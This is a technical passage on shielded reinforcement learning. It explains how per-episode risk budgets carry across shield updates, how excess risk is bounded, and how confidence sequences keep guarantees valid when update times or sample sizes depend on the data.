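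Designers can also obtain an episode guarantee by giving each step a fixed share of the risk, as the per-step tolerances in Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield do. This is simpler, but the shares become very small. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, derive how safe each step must be for a whole mission to stay safe with a given probability. For a 95% chance over 100 steps, each step must be safe with 99.95% probability. The rule is conservative because it adds up the risks of the steps as if no mission could be unsafe at more than one of them.

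### The survival test

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect all their samples before building a single shield, so they never have to transfer a budget from one shield to another. Their conditions nevertheless show when a transfer is possible. Suppose a new shield takes over in state $s$ while the agent has budget $y$. The new shield can work with that budget exactly when

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) \le y.$$

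If this survival test succeeds and the true model is in the new confidence set, the probability of a violation from $s$ onward is at most $y$. The old shield's risk budget already included that much risk for this state, so the original bound $p$ for the whole episode still holds.

Wang and Gros prove a related result for controllers that replan at every step using a known model. Under a fixed plan, the probability of completing the mission safely stays at its initial level only on average, and bad luck can take the system to a state where no plan meets the original requirement. They therefore compare each new plan with the previous one from the current state. If the new plan's probability of safety is at least $\gamma_k$ times the old plan's at each step $k$, the probability for the whole mission is at least the initial one times the product of all the $\gamma_k$. If every $\gamma_k$ is 1,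 replanning does not lower this bound. With ten replans at 0.99, the bound falls from an initial 97% to about 88%. The old plan always passes the comparison, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. The result holds only if both plans are evaluated with the same correct model, which a shield update does not provide.

The survival test can succeed even when the agent is outside the new winning region. Suppose the walking robot is certain to reach the ledge and arrives with its whole budget of 0.05. The new robust value is 0.06, so the test fails. If the robot instead reaches the ledge with probability 0.5 and the other branch carries no risk, it can declare 0.10 for the ledge and 0 for the other branch, since these average 0.05. The ledge is still outside the new region, but the test succeeds because 0.06 is less than 0.10. If the robot takes the detour, the risk for the whole episode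 is $0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.03$.

Conversely, an agent with only 1% of its budget left fails the test in a state whose new robust value is 2%, even though that state is well inside the new region.

The new shield must start from the remaining budget, not from $p$. In the two rooms, suppose the agent has declared a budget of 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$. If an update in $s_2$ resets the budget to 0.5, the agent may take the fatal action there with probability 0.5. The total risk then rises from 0.5 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

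The test can also succeed when the risk for the whole episode is too high, because the remaining budget may come from a model that was wrong. Suppose the update that changes the risks on the ledge also shows that the robot reaches the ledge with probability 0.9, not 0.5. The test still compares 0.06 with 0.10 and succeeds, but the true risk for the episode is now $0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.054$, which exceeds the threshold. The robot declared a budget of 0.10 for the ledge on the false assumption that it would reach the ledge only half the time.

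Engineers can catch this error by checking past declarations against the new model. The declared budgets of 0.10 and 0 now average 0.09, so both must be multiplied by 5/9. The ledge's budget falls to about 0.056, and the test fails, as it should. For a longer run, engineers would repeat the correction for every past step, which requires a record of the budgets declared for branches the agent did not take. The correction at each step must be the same for all branches. If engineers chose it to suit the branch the robot is in, they would repeat the mistake of the two rooms.

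### What remains when the test fails

If the test fails, a weaker guarantee is still possible. The following bound is not in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' paper but is derived here by extending their budget argument to several updates.

Let update $i$ find the agent in state $s_i$ with budget $y_i$, and let $V_i$ be the robust value under the new model. The excess is the amount by which the new value exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not:

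$$e_i = \max\bigl(0,\; V_i(s_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

The new shield starts with the budget $y_i + e_i$, which is the old budget plus the least increase that lets the shield work at all. Then

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; p \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i e_i\Bigr] \;+\; \Pr(\text{some confidence set misses the truth}),$$

where a set misses the truth if it excludes the real transition probabilities at any time while its shield is in force.

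The bound holds because the budget's expected value cannot grow between updates while the current set contains the truth, and update $i$ raises it by $e_i$. Until a wrong set is in use, the expected budget is at most $p$ plus the expected sum of the excesses. The budget is always 1 when a violation occurs, so the probability of a violation before a wrong set is in use is at most the same amount. The last term of the bound counts every run with a wrong set as a violation. This requires that the agent obeys its shield throughout and that the robust values cover the rest of the episode.

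If the robot is certain to be on the ledge with a budget of 0.05 when the shield changes, the excess is 0.01 and the first two terms add up to 0.06. If only half of all episodes lead there, and the budget is 0.05 either way, the sum is 0.055. In the example where the robot reaches the ledge more often than the old model predicted, the test succeeds and the excess is zero, so only the last term covers the error.

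If the environment does not change and every confidence set is correct, designers can avoid the excess by intersecting the new set with the old one, as in variant A of the ledge example. The robust value then cannot rise above its old value, which was within the budget. If the intersection is empty, either a set was wrong, which the last term already accounts for, or the environment has changed.

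The excess therefore matters most when the environment changes. Each set then needs to be correct only while its shield is in force, and an old set that was correct before the change doesn't help after it. The extra risk is real, and no choice of shield can remove it.

The same problem arises in control theory with *recursive feasibility*, the property that a controller that can find a plan now will be able to find one later. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) lets a controller relax its constraints when it would otherwise have no plan, but only by the smallest possible amount, and requires the relaxation to have certain probabilistic properties. Shield designers have no comparable control over the expected excess, because it depends on future data. They can estimate it by simulating plausible updates or record it during operation.

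An agent whose budget has just been raised to $V_i(s_i)$ can take only the safest actions, so its shield behaves like a best-effort shield with no tolerance. Returning to safety does not restore the budget. A robot that completes the detour reaches safe ground with a budget of zero and may take no action that carries any risk for the rest of the episode. If engineers gave it a new 5% budget on arrival, the bound for the episode would rise from 0.06 to $0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.05 = 0.107$.

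### Confidence over many updates

The last term in the bound grows with the number of updates unless designers plan for it. At the 0.1 per update that Brorholt and colleagues use, it can reach 1 after ten updates, and the bound is then worthless. A simple remedy is to give update $i$ the error probability

$$\delta_i = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 i^2}.$$

The sum of $1/i^2$ over all positive integers is $\pi^2/6$, so these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ however many updates follow. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the first update gets 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the hundredth about 0.000003.

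The intervals widen only modestly because the width of a Hoeffding interval depends on the logarithm of the error probability. For a single transition, the interval at the hundredth update is 1.9 times as wide as an interval with an error probability of 0.05 from the same data. For a model with 5,000 transitions, designers must divide the error probability among the transitions anyway, and the interval at the hundredth update is only 34% wider than it would be with that division alone.

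This schedule should run for as long as the robot keeps learning, without restarting at each episode. The bound for a single episode is correct when averaged over all the data that engineers might have collected, but if a confidence set misses the truth, every episode under that shield could be too dangerous.

The schedule also assumes that the engineers fix the number of samples for each update in advance. A program that uses the data to decide when to update breaks this assumption. For example, it might check the delivery robot's ramp after every trial and admit the ramp as soon as the upper bound on its risk falls below 5%. It would then tend to admit the ramp just after a lucky series of trials, when the estimated risk is most likely to be too low. Statistical tests that trigger an update when the environment seems to change cause the same problem.

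Fixing the update times in advance is not enough if the agent's behaviour determines how much data each action gets. If an action fails early by chance, the next shield may block it, leaving no new data to correct the estimate. The number of samples for that action then depends on their results, even though the update times do not.

Statisticians call this the problem of peeking. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing a sample size after looking at the data as a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval for each sample size, and with the stated probability, all the intervals contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference from an ordinary interval to where the words "for all sample sizes" appear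 in the guarantee. An ordinary interval's guarantee applies to each sample size separately, while a confidence sequence's guarantee covers all of them together and so remains valid no matter when the program stops.

Applying the schedule above to the number of samples instead of the number of updates gives one such sequence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind, with error probabilities that have a finite sum over all sample sizes, to obtain a risk bound that holds at times chosen from the data.

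This protection requires more trials on the ramp. Suppose the observed slip frequencies stay at 0.1 and 0.2 and the error probability for each action is 0.05. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 430 trials per action are enough to bring the ramp's robust value down to 5%. A program that may stop after any trial needs about 2,300. If the program checks only at 100, 200, 400 trials and so on, the ramp just misses the threshold at 800 trials and joins the region at 1,600.

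According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), more refined constructions give intervals that can shrink at the same rate as ordinary ones, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Spending a safety budget

Feng and colleagues protect their shields against the same problem differently, by giving each run a safety budget that limits the total probability that any bound inferred from data is wrong. A violation budget instead limits the accidents that can happen even when the model is right. Their shields allow no such accidents, so in the bound above $p$ is zero and the safety budget accounts for the last term.

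At each control cycle, an inference policy decides how much of the budget to use for improving a bound and which measurements to combine. The program subtracts that amount from the budget and skips any update that needs more than what remains. Feng and colleagues prove that a run that starts in a safe state with a budget of $\varepsilon$ stays safe throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Once the budget is used up, the agent can't update its bounds, but it can keep operating under the last ones.

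The proof requires the inference policy's choices to depend only on which measurements are available and in which states the agent took them, not on the measured values. Otherwise an agent could measure the same quantity many times and keep the most favourable result. For example, if it computed 20 independent upper bounds, each wrong 5% of the time, and kept the lowest, that bound would be wrong 64% of the time.

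The program also never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle. The agent's next state may depend on what it measured in this cycle, so a later choice based on that state could amount to cherry-picking even if the policy never received the measured value. Shields that pool all their data at every update, like those of Brorholt and colleagues, break this rule, so they need confidence sequences, which remain valid when the same data are used in several updates.

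When a robot trains over many episodes, the per-episode budgets add up. Feng and colleagues used $10^{-7}$ per episode in most of their experiments, which would total $10^{-3}$ over 10,000 episodes.

The experiments involved trains, a robot looking for a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft avoiding another one. Unshielded agents crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training, depending on the task, and shielded agents never crashed. Shields that made no updates also prevented every crash, but agents using them earned less reward. In the river task, for example, they scored −5.0, compared with 4.2 with the adaptive shield, because the robot could not cross until the shield had learned where the bridge was. A few thousand episodes are too few to test a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, so the evidence for the bound is the proof, which assumes that the designers know the distribution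 of the measurement noise and that the unknown quantities do not change during the run.
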